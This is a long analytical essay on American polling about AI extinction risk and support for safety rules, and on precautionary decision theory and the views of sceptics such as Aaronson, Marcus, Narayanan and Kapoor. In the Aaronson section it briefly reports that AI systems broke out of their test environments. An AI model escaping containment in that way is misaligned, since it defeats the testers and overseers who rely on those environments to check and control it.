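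If people base their support on the probabilities they state, the tax should be popular in the percentage group without examples and very unpopular in the odds group with examples. If support is about the same in all four groups, people are probably relying on something vaguer, such as a sense that the danger is small but real. A fifth group that answered only the policy questions would show whether merely being asked for a probability makes people want more protection.

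## The American public in 2026: support for safety rules among people who are not worried

In 2023 most Americans thought AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity, but most also wanted the government to regulate it. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults that April and adjusted the results to match the population. It found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. Yet 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, while 25% opposed it, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines.

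Most Americans are now worried. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest and several company leaders called for a slowdown. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked a similar question in 2023, 46% were concerned.

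Support for restrictions has not clearly risen with concern. YouGov found 58–61% support for a pause in 2023, and a Politico poll found 48% in September 2026. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after the warnings, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found 64%. These comparisons are rough because the pollsters asked different questions, but they suggest that much of the public wanted restraint before it feared for human survival.

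It's also unclear whether people now think extinction is more likely. In spring 2023, polls found that 9%, 22% or 44% of Americans called it likely, depending on whether the question covered ten years, 50 years or all time, and on the answer choices.

### The minimum overlap

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September. Asked about human survival, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this.

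The 25% who were unconcerned and the 86% who supported the standards add up to more than 100%, so some people must belong to both groups:

86% + 25% − 100% = 11%

At least 11% of adults are therefore unconcerned about human survival but still want the standards, which is 44% of the unconcerned. Sampling error could move the 11% by about four points either way, but the true overlap is probably larger, because this minimum assumes that everyone who did not support the standards was unconcerned. Even under that assumption, supporters among the unconcerned would slightly outnumber opponents, by 11% of adults to 9%.

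The same calculation works for the poll's other questions. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports how many respondents favor putting safety before innovation.

| Position | Share of all adults | Minimum share of the unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are important | 91% | 64% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 44% |
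| Safety should come before innovation | 81% | 24% |
| Slow or stop development | 77% | 8% |
| Stop until companies' systems can be evaluated for safety | 30% | 0% |

The last two rows come from a question that offered four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The other 23% picked one of the remaining options or gave no opinion. A minimum of 0% means only that the totals are compatible with no unconcerned person wanting to stop, though some may want to.

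The totals also can't show that people who dismiss the danger entirely want safety standards. The 14% of adults who didn't support the standards could include all of the 11% who were "not concerned at all", in which case the only unconcerned supporters would be people who were "not so concerned". The poll therefore establishes that many mildly unconcerned people support the rules, but finding out whether people who were "not concerned at all" do too would require each respondent's answers to both questions.

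In 2023, supporting safety rules without being worried was much more common. At least 48% of adults must have wanted FDA-style regulation without thinking extinction within 50 years even moderately likely. Since then, a large part of the public seems to have become worried and kept supporting rules.

### Concern is not a probability

Rethink Priorities objected to YouGov's question in 2023 because people could interpret "concerned" in several ways. They might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably say "very concerned". The 73% may therefore include many people who think extinction unlikely. If so, far more people think extinction unlikely and still support strong precautions than the 11% suggests.

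The Politico poll asked about levels of risk, which is closer to asking for a probability. The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

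When respondents chose between two statements about what to do, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Only 37% of adults called the risk significant or almost certain, so at least 11% wanted a pause without rating the risk that highly. Conversely, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

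Words such as "moderate" are still hard to translate into numbers. A 5% chance of rain is small, but most people would call a 5% chance of a plane crash enormous. A respondent who gives the same probability as the median AI researcher could choose "moderate" or "significant" because the outcome is so bad. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous, since a person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still doubt that it will.

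In the CBS News poll of the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they preferred slowing development to stopping it. In all three polls, the public was worried and wanted slower development, but support for a halt was much weaker.

### Stronger measures get less support

Support was lower for stopping (30%) than for standards (86%), as the break-even rule predicts, because stopping would mean giving up more. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because people could accept or reject the standards on their own, whereas they had to choose between stopping and three other options, including slowing down. Many of the 47% who chose slowing down might prefer stopping to doing nothing.

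In surveys that ask about several measures, support similarly falls as the measures get stricter. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, covers 2,000 adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. On a separate question, 30% said that nobody should ever build superhuman AI (AI that far exceeds the best people at almost all mental work).

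When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, voters preferred mandatory standards to every policy they were paired with. A pair has no middle option, so the popularity of standards doesn't depend on their being the moderate choice in a list.

Support for restrictions also depends on what people expect to lose from them. Economists who study AI often assume that it will bring rapid growth or longer lives, so a ban would mean giving up a great deal. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. For someone in the majority, the cost *C* of slowing AI down may be close to zero or even negative, which would make the precaution worth having however unlikely they think a catastrophe is.

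Quinnipiac presented "even if it slows down AI development" as a drawback of safety standards, but 77% of respondents wanted to slow or stop development anyway, so most saw a slowdown as an added benefit. The 86% is therefore good evidence that people want safety standards, but not that they would give up something they value to have them.

Falling behind China is a more serious drawback for many Americans. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters chose developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" sounds appealing and commits the country to very little, so we can't tell how many of these voters would accept falling behind. In the 2026 Claims Journal report, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China is important,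 so at least half of all adults must both hold that view and want safety to come before innovation.

When the Politico poll combined a stronger measure, a pause, with a reminder of AI's benefits, only 48% chose it. It's impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the pause and how much from the reminder. A proper experiment would use the same rule for everyone and vary only the stated downside, for example nothing, $100 a year per household or a two-year delay to new medicines. The questions in these polls mention slower progress, foreign competition or lost benefits, but no sum of money or particular loss.

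Jerusalem Demsas, editor of the magazine The Argument, makes the same complaint about questions on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Voters say they would support one if AI destroyed many jobs, but their answers may depend on whether they imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000, and few have thought that through.

### How much the wording matters

Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, could easily have inflated Quinnipiac's 86%, because almost nobody opposes "safety standards" in the abstract. The AI Policy Institute instead asked voters to choose between two policies, which gave them no single proposal to agree with, and 78% still preferred mandatory standards, while 14% preferred no regulation. If agreement bias caused the whole difference between the two polls, it added eight points to Quinnipiac's result. This is only a rough guide to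 the size of the effect, because the AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group and surveyed likely voters.

Some respondents agree with incompatible proposals. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. "Heavily regulated development" was the most popular approach in this group, so at least 52% supported that too, and some must have supported both. These workers presumably understood the words, so carelessness or politeness is a more likely explanation than ignorance.

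In 2023, YouGov tried three versions of its question about a pause. One mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and another briefly stated the opposing view. Support was between 58% and 61% for all three. Rethink Priorities then tried a more neutral version, which said that "some" leaders had signed and others disagreed, and support was 51%. Part of the difference may reflect people taking a neutral position, since one in five did so and opposition was only slightly higher than in YouGov's polls.

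Offering a neutral answer can have a large effect on poll results. In March 2026, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In a survey from about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Many people who say they oppose something may therefore have no strong view.

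Pollsters can also get different results from nearly the same question. Monmouth University found 55% support for FDA-style regulation of AI in January 2023, and Rethink Priorities found 70% three months later with very similar wording. So a gap of 10 or even 15 points between two polls is weak evidence that opinion has changed or that one phrase is more persuasive than another.

All of this is minor compared with the odds format's effect on the graduates' estimates of AI risk. People's support for a policy seems more stable than their estimates of the probability that is supposed to justify it. Question wording could turn a bare majority for a pause into a minority, but it is very unlikely to account for the support for safety standards.

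### Distrust, misuse and jobs

People can want someone other than the companies to check AI systems without fearing extinction. They want health inspectors in restaurants even if they don't expect to be poisoned, because they don't think owners should inspect their own restaurants. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that only 5% in Quinnipiac's March poll believed organisations representing their interests were driving AI development.

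But support is too broad for distrust, or any other single attitude, to explain fully. Twenty-four per cent of adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders, and by the overlap calculation at least 42% of them supported independent standards. Of the 34% who expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, at least 59% did.

People can distrust company leaders without dismissing their warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of adults thought that leaders who say AI could kill humanity believe it, while 26% called it marketing. If an executive thinks a product may kill everyone and keeps building it, people have an obvious reason to want outside control.

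People want rules even though they don't trust the people who would write them, which is harder to explain. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% trust the Republicans more. Under the break-even rule, someone who expects incompetent regulators should assign a low value to *r*, the share of the risk that a rule removes, and should therefore want fewer rules. The word "independent" may have helped Quinnipiac's respondents imagine someone better than a politician in charge.

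Worry about misuse is a particularly plausible reason for supporting safety standards. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A person who thinks AI will never turn on humanity may still want tests of whether it would help a criminal design a virus or attack a power grid. They could honestly say they are "not so concerned" about future AI systems threatening human survival, and be among the 11%.

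Jobs are an even more widespread worry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many say the same of keeping AI under human control. A truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the article said his main concern was job losses, including his own. Nearly eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from such losses.

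But a safety standard wouldn't save a truck driver's job, because a self-driving truck that passes every test would still replace him. Fear of unemployment therefore better explains why 77% want to slow or stop AI than why 86% want standards. Worries about jobs and worries about safety lead people to support different policies, so strict testing might still leave many voters unhappy.

### Whether support depends on beliefs about the risk

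The most useful evidence comes from comparing the same people's answers to questions about AI's dangers and about policy. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

| Expected impact of AI on the United States over ten years | Share who say the government has done too little |
|---|---|
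| Very positive | 43% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
| Very negative | 83% |

Pessimism about AI nearly doubles support for more regulation, but even among the most optimistic respondents, 43% wanted more. If the whole public had been that optimistic and had answered the same way, support would have been about two-thirds of its actual 65%. Only 7% of respondents, around 90 people, were in the most optimistic group, so the 43% figure could be wrong by ten points or more. The survey also measured views of AI's general impact, which doesn't separate worries about extinction from worries about unemployment or electricity bills.

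Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 56% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest and 57% wanted the government to regulate it strictly. At least 13% of Republicans, or nearly a quarter of the confident ones, must therefore have held both views. Republicans were 12 points more likely than Democrats to be confident in AI, but only five points less likely to want strict regulation.

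Rethink Priorities came closest to testing whether support depends on how likely people think extinction is. It used a regression, which estimates how one answer varies with another while holding the rest constant. The regression included people's worry about AI, whether they expected more good or harm from it, whether they thought it would surpass human intelligence, and characteristics such as age and party. After these adjustments, people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were still more supportive of a pause. They also tended to be more supportive of FDA-style regulation, but that result was too uncertain to rely on. General optimism about AI was associated with opposition to both measures.

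If people see a pause as the more burdensome measure, this pattern is roughly what sound decision-making would produce, since the probability a person assigns to catastrophe matters most for burdensome precautions. But a short pause might be less burdensome than decades of FDA-style licensing, which can delay a product for years. Respondents may have seen an FDA for AI as ordinary government and a pause as drastic, without thinking about how burdensome either would be.

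The results are also more than three years old, and party loyalties have since become more important. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 58% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump voters. They differed less about the risk, which 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters called at least moderate. Trump opposes slowing AI down, and some people may now take their view of a pause from their party.

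### People who think extinction likely and rank other issues higher

Conversely, some voters think an AI catastrophe likely but do not make AI a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

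Thinking extinction likely but ranking other issues above it is harder to defend than supporting precautions against an unlikely disaster. Someone who puts extinction at 5% can reasonably care more about rent, but by the break-even rule, a person who thinks it more likely than not should accept enormous sacrifices to prevent it. It's difficult to think of two issues that matter more.

"Don't care" may still be too harsh. Voters could name only two issues, and they may have chosen the ones they expect politicians to make a difference on. They may also think of extinction as centuries away. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their lives. This fits Rethink Priorities' 2023 finding that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI from day to day. In the Argument poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries,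 but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most.

Alternatively, many of the 27% may not believe what they told the pollster, at least not in the way they believe that prices are rising. Answering "likely" has no consequences for them, and the word can express unease as well as a probability above 50%. If so, their low ranking of AI is better evidence of what they believe than their answer about extinction.

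Jain also thinks opinion could change quickly in a crisis, and the poll came three months before the September warnings. But of the roughly 6% of voters who already put AI among their top two issues, about two-thirds apparently did not think it likely to cause extinction. In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly, so only about 2% held both views. The other 4% ranked AI highly without thinking extinction likely.

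## Sceptics of AI doom who still want precautions

Polls can show that someone doubts an AI catastrophe and supports a precaution, but they rarely show why that person holds both views. Sceptics who defend precautions in writing explain their reasoning. Some start from a probability of catastrophe, while others refuse to give one.

### A 2% risk and a similar chance of rescue

In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2%. This is the risk he would tolerate, not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, though some readers took it for his estimate. Someone who would accept a 2% risk but thinks the risk is 30% should want AI development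 to stop.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson estimated a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central role in saving humanity, but he still wanted research to proceed "with extreme caution".

He could want caution and still oppose a ban because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a 2% chance of preventing extinction from something else, such as nuclear war. Abandoning AI removes both chances, so humanity's overall chance of survival stays the same. A safety measure that halves the danger without reducing the benefit raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, or about 80 million lives in expectation. A measure that halves both leaves it unchanged. On these figures, the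 best precautions make AI safer without making it much less useful.

Aaronson's 2% estimate was low partly because he doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepted that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, but thought building one would take some effort, since education tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities. The estimate also covered only a narrow set of catastrophes. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause this century far higher, and expected AI to be involved in some way if one happened.

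In 2023 Scott Aaronson opposed shutting down language models. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, and he feared that if experts called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would learn to ignore them. In his 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name, he says he is much less confident of doom than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, but is convinced that governments need to be more cautious. In the comments he specified more regulation of safety and transparency, and more research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He has been less decided about a pause, and says in *Quips are what I've got* that he has no belief system that could settle the question.

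Aaronson is no longer a sceptic. After AI systems broke out of their test environments and solved famous mathematical problems, he conceded in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. He encouraged other mathematicians to move into alignment research. He still objects to some restrictions. In June 2026 he condemned the US government for forcing Anthropic to withdraw a model while leaving a comparable OpenAI model alone.

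Aaronson's 2% estimate is nearly four years old and shouldn't be quoted as his current view. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raises his confidence in P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about the limits of computation, from 95% to 96%, but gives no figure for extinction. He never trusted his long-range forecasts much, and told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he couldn't predict discoveries in his own small field a few years ahead, let alone the effects of AI over a century. His support for precautions grew as he came to see AI as more dangerous, which is what one would expect from sound decision-making.

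### Extinction unlikely, lesser catastrophes less so

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that he found it hard to construct a realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, because people are resourceful and live all over the globe. Even Covid-19 killed only about one in 1,000 people. He was more worried about what he called p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills, say, 1% or more of the population, which he thought "a lot higher". In one of his examples, criminals who have bet on a fall in share prices use AI to shut down the US power grid. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war.

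His essay gives no figure for either probability, but a hypothetical one shows how much regulation his view could support. If there is a 5% chance of an event that kills 1% of people, each person has a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying in it. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk is worth $5,000 per person, or $1.7 trillion for the United States. Someone could therefore rule out extinction and still support very expensive rules.

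However, extinction is harder to leave out of the calculation than this suggests. It would kill 100 times as many people as an event that kills 1% of humanity, so the smaller event has to be 100 times as likely to account for as many expected deaths. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% would need to put the smaller catastrophe at 10% for the expected deaths to be equal. Marcus could reply that extinction is much less likely than 0.1%, or that governments know more about protecting power grids than about controlling a superintelligence.

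He has backed strong measures. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and in May he asked the US Senate for safety reviews before wide release, similar to the FDA's reviews of medicines. But he wrote that the probabilities are neither high enough nor imminent enough to justify bombing data centres.

Marcus's estimate has changed since then. The announcement of *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, a debate in May 2025, gave one debater's p(doom) as about 50% and the other's as below 1%. The lower figure was evidently Marcus's. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus wrote that he had changed his mind because of Elon Musk, who had money, political influence and a taste for risk, and had more or less admitted that he didn't know how to control his own company's AI. Marcus's fear is that a reckless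 person will have poorly controlled AI, which doesn't need to be superintelligent.

Marcus still rejects the most alarming forecasts. When a former Anthropic employee said on television that humanity might be gone in five years, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that viewers needn't worry about that. He accepts that AI poses many real risks, but he thinks talk of doom has attracted investors and so made the leading companies richer and more powerful. The growth in those companies' sales seems a simpler explanation for the investment. A month later, Marcus was calling for more regulation, arguing that AI will cost lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's frameworks are enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

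### Refusing to give a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability of AI extinction at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of making such an estimate. They argue that counting past cases won't work, because nothing similar enough to an AI extinction has ever happened. Nobody has a theory of AI from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from observations and physics. The third way is personal judgement, but a good record on elections doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, because it would take a great many rare events to reveal the difference.

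They also argue that a liberal democracy can't legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a risk estimate nobody can check is such a belief. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They favour policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. These include defences against cyberattacks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and research on the risks. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. They think too many people already know how to build it for such limits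 to hold, and that depending on a few companies would create single points of failure. They kept to this position in a joint text with the *AI 2027* forecasters, who expect far faster change.

The mathematical results that alarmed Aaronson are evidence against the view that AI's abilities would improve slowly. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which is mainly about how long businesses and institutions take to adopt a technology. But if a system can do damage before most companies have adopted it, there would be much less time to build resilience than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

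### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Someone who thinks any single figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe would be false precision can still have a range in mind, such as "somewhere between 1% and 10%". Philosophers call such a set of credences an imprecise probability. The range is useful when every value in it leads to the same decision. A person with this range should support a measure that is worth taking if the probability is above 0.1%, and oppose one that is worth taking only if it is above 50%. They need a further rule only when the threshold falls within their range, at 4% for example.

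Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, recommends that policymakers first find the probabilities of catastrophe at which their decision would change, and then check whether any of these thresholds lies within the range of plausible estimates. If none does, more work on estimating p(doom) would be wasted.

The table gives three options with invented payoffs, where higher is better.

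| Option | AI proves controllable | AI proves dangerous | Expected value if the danger is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed freely | 100 | −1,000 | 89 |
| Proceed and build defences | 95 | −300 | 91 |
| Restrict AI heavily | 60 | −50 | 59 |

Building defences has the highest expected value. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favours heavy restriction. Its worst outcome is −50, compared with −300 or −1,000 for the other options. Maximin doesn't take probabilities into account, so it would favour heavy restriction even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

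Defences also have the highest expected value at every probability from about 0.7% to 12%. A government that knows only that the probability is between 1% and 10% can therefore choose defences without a more precise estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience in much the same way.

But the case depends on the figure of −300, which assumes that defences would prevent most of the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that no defence works against a hostile superintelligence. If the figure were −950, defences would never be the best option, and it would be best to proceed freely below about 4% and restrict heavily above it.

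Some measures are worthwhile at some probabilities in the range but not at others. One cautious rule for these cases is to compare the options by their lowest expected values and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal basis in 1989. With a range of 1% to 10%, the lowest values are −10 for proceeding freely, 55.5 for defences and 49 for restriction, so defences are still the best option. If the range extends to 20%, restriction is best, with a lowest value of 38 against 16 for defences. The argument about probability then becomes an argument about where the range should end, and if the range has to include everyone's estimate, a single pessimist can decide the outcome.

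Averaging over the range avoids this, but Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and considers it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. The spread matters when deciding whether to do more research, because research might show that the danger is far smaller or larger than the average. But someone who maximises expected value needs only the mean to make a decision that can't wait.

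### When the worst case should decide

Maximin makes a poor general rule. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a person following it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions. He takes the first three from John Rawls and adds the last himself:

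- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster doesn't count.

Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports the one about missing probabilities. The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. A patient whom AI might cure, or anyone who hopes AI will save humanity from another disaster, cares a great deal about the difference between 60 and 100. Critics also dispute whether extinction is realistic, at least in the near future. Gardiner's conditions therefore support applying maximin to measures that give up little,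 such as strict security for the most dangerous models, much more strongly than they support applying it to a permanent ban.

Maximin is only one reading of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a weaker version, that a lack of full scientific certainty isn't a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Marcus comes close to this when he writes that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction". Under strong versions, the people who want to introduce a technology have the burden of proving it safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the government that wants to restrict it.

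The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle but defends a version for catastrophic harm. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argues that regulators should consider the expected harm from a catastrophe even when it is very unlikely, and may pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. When regulators can't assign probabilities, they may act to prevent the worst case, but they should first consider what they would lose by doing so and how much worse that case is than the alternatives. This is close to the view of Gary Marcus, who wants strong regulation but not regardless of its drawbacks.

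In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires a precaution to be proportionate, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it for creating a danger of its own. Efficiency requires the government to choose the least costly of the consistent measures. A ban on AI would be inefficient if independent testing removed the same danger at lower cost.

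### Where Pascal's mugging stops

If a loss is big enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue two years later. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the offer until the expected reward exceeds the value of the wallet. Similarly, if the −1,000 in the table became −1 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be an expected loss of 1,000.

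Reasoning from tiny probabilities of vast outcomes can also support rushing ahead. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Anyone who places an astronomical value on the future superintelligence would bring can argue against any delay, even if the chance of losing that future through excessive caution is tiny. Since this reasoning can support opposite policies, it is a poor guide to either.

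Ignoring every risk below a strict probability cut-off has odd results. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. If 10,000 laboratories each run an independent 1-in-20,000 risk of releasing a deadly virus, each risk is below that cut-off, but the chance of at least one release is 39%.

As a rough guide, though, the objection stops applying once the probability reaches about 1 in 10,000. Governments routinely deal with risks of that size. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, generally aims to keep the lifetime risk of cancer from a contaminated site between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Aaronson's 2% is 200 times Buffon's threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times it. At either probability, substantial precautions can be justified without assuming an astronomical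 loss. But at the college graduates' 1 in 30 million, a costly measure could be justified only if the loss were far greater than the deaths of everyone now alive.

When the estimated probability of catastrophe is between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, a good test is whether the precaution is still worthwhile when only people alive today are counted. If it is, the argument for it is not a Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous possible loss is used to justify acting on a tiny probability. If the precaution is worthwhile only when trillions of future lives are counted, the conclusion rests almost entirely on the size of the loss, and an error in the probability could easily reverse it.

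The test should also cover how much the measure changes the probability, since a person can be quite worried about a disaster and have almost no chance of preventing it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he doesn't know how worried he should be. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure counts only people now alive. If 100 mathematicians shared the work equally, each would lower the probability by 1 in 100,000, which looks more like a Pascal's mugging. But treating each share as negligible would be the same mistake as ignoring each of the 10,000 laboratories.

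Gowers's figure is still a hope, with no evidence yet that mathematicians can achieve it. That weakness is a doubt about whether the precaution works, so "Pascal's mugging" is the wrong name for it.

### Precautions with dangers of their own

Sunstein's main complaint about strong precautionary principles is that they forbid everything. A government that has to prevent any activity that might kill many people can't allow advanced AI, but it also can't delay it if the delay would mean losing cures for deadly diseases. Aaronson's favourite example is nuclear power. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s believed they were protecting the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste. He argues that they increased fossil fuel use, and so worsened climate change, by making reactors slower and more expensive to build.

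Steel's consistency test deals with part of this. It rules out a precaution only if the danger it creates is credible and serious enough for the precautionary principle to apply to it too. By that standard, a regulator in 1975 might have had too little evidence about the climate to reject the restrictions on nuclear power, though a regulator in 2000 would have had plenty. The test can't settle cases where both dangers are credible. Regulators then have to compare how large and how likely the dangers are, and the principle becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis with extra weight on disasters.

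The case for pausing AI depends largely on whether the pause would end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that regulating AI too heavily would do very little harm compared with regulating it too lightly. She also thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. wolajacy expects the opposite, because recent progress has depended on a surge of investment that would end with a pause and be difficult to restart.

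Grace is right that the knowledge would survive, and a short pause for testing would give investors little reason to leave for good. But an open-ended halt is riskier than she allows, because a country can know how to build something valuable and still build very little of it for decades, as happened with nuclear power. A pause with a fixed end date, or with published conditions for resuming, comes much closer to passing Steel's test.

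Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing on similar grounds. If only a few approved companies may build powerful AI, a failure or an abuse of power at one of them affects everybody. Marcus also worries about concentrated power, although the largest companies might find it easiest to afford the safety reviews he has asked for. Regulators could reduce that danger by reviewing only the most capable systems, but the largest companies would still be nearly the only ones building those systems.

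### Whether a refusal hides a number

People who decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe still have to support or oppose precautions, and their choice implies something about that probability. Suppose a licensing scheme has the same cost and effect as the earlier measure, which breaks even at a probability of 0.1%. A critic who accepts those figures but opposes the scheme is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%, even if they say nobody can know it.

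Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they don't accept the inputs. They expect nonproliferation, which restricts who may build AI, to fail and to create new weaknesses. If they are right, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. This is a good answer for nonproliferation, but it doesn't work for a measure that they think would reduce the danger and have no other benefits.

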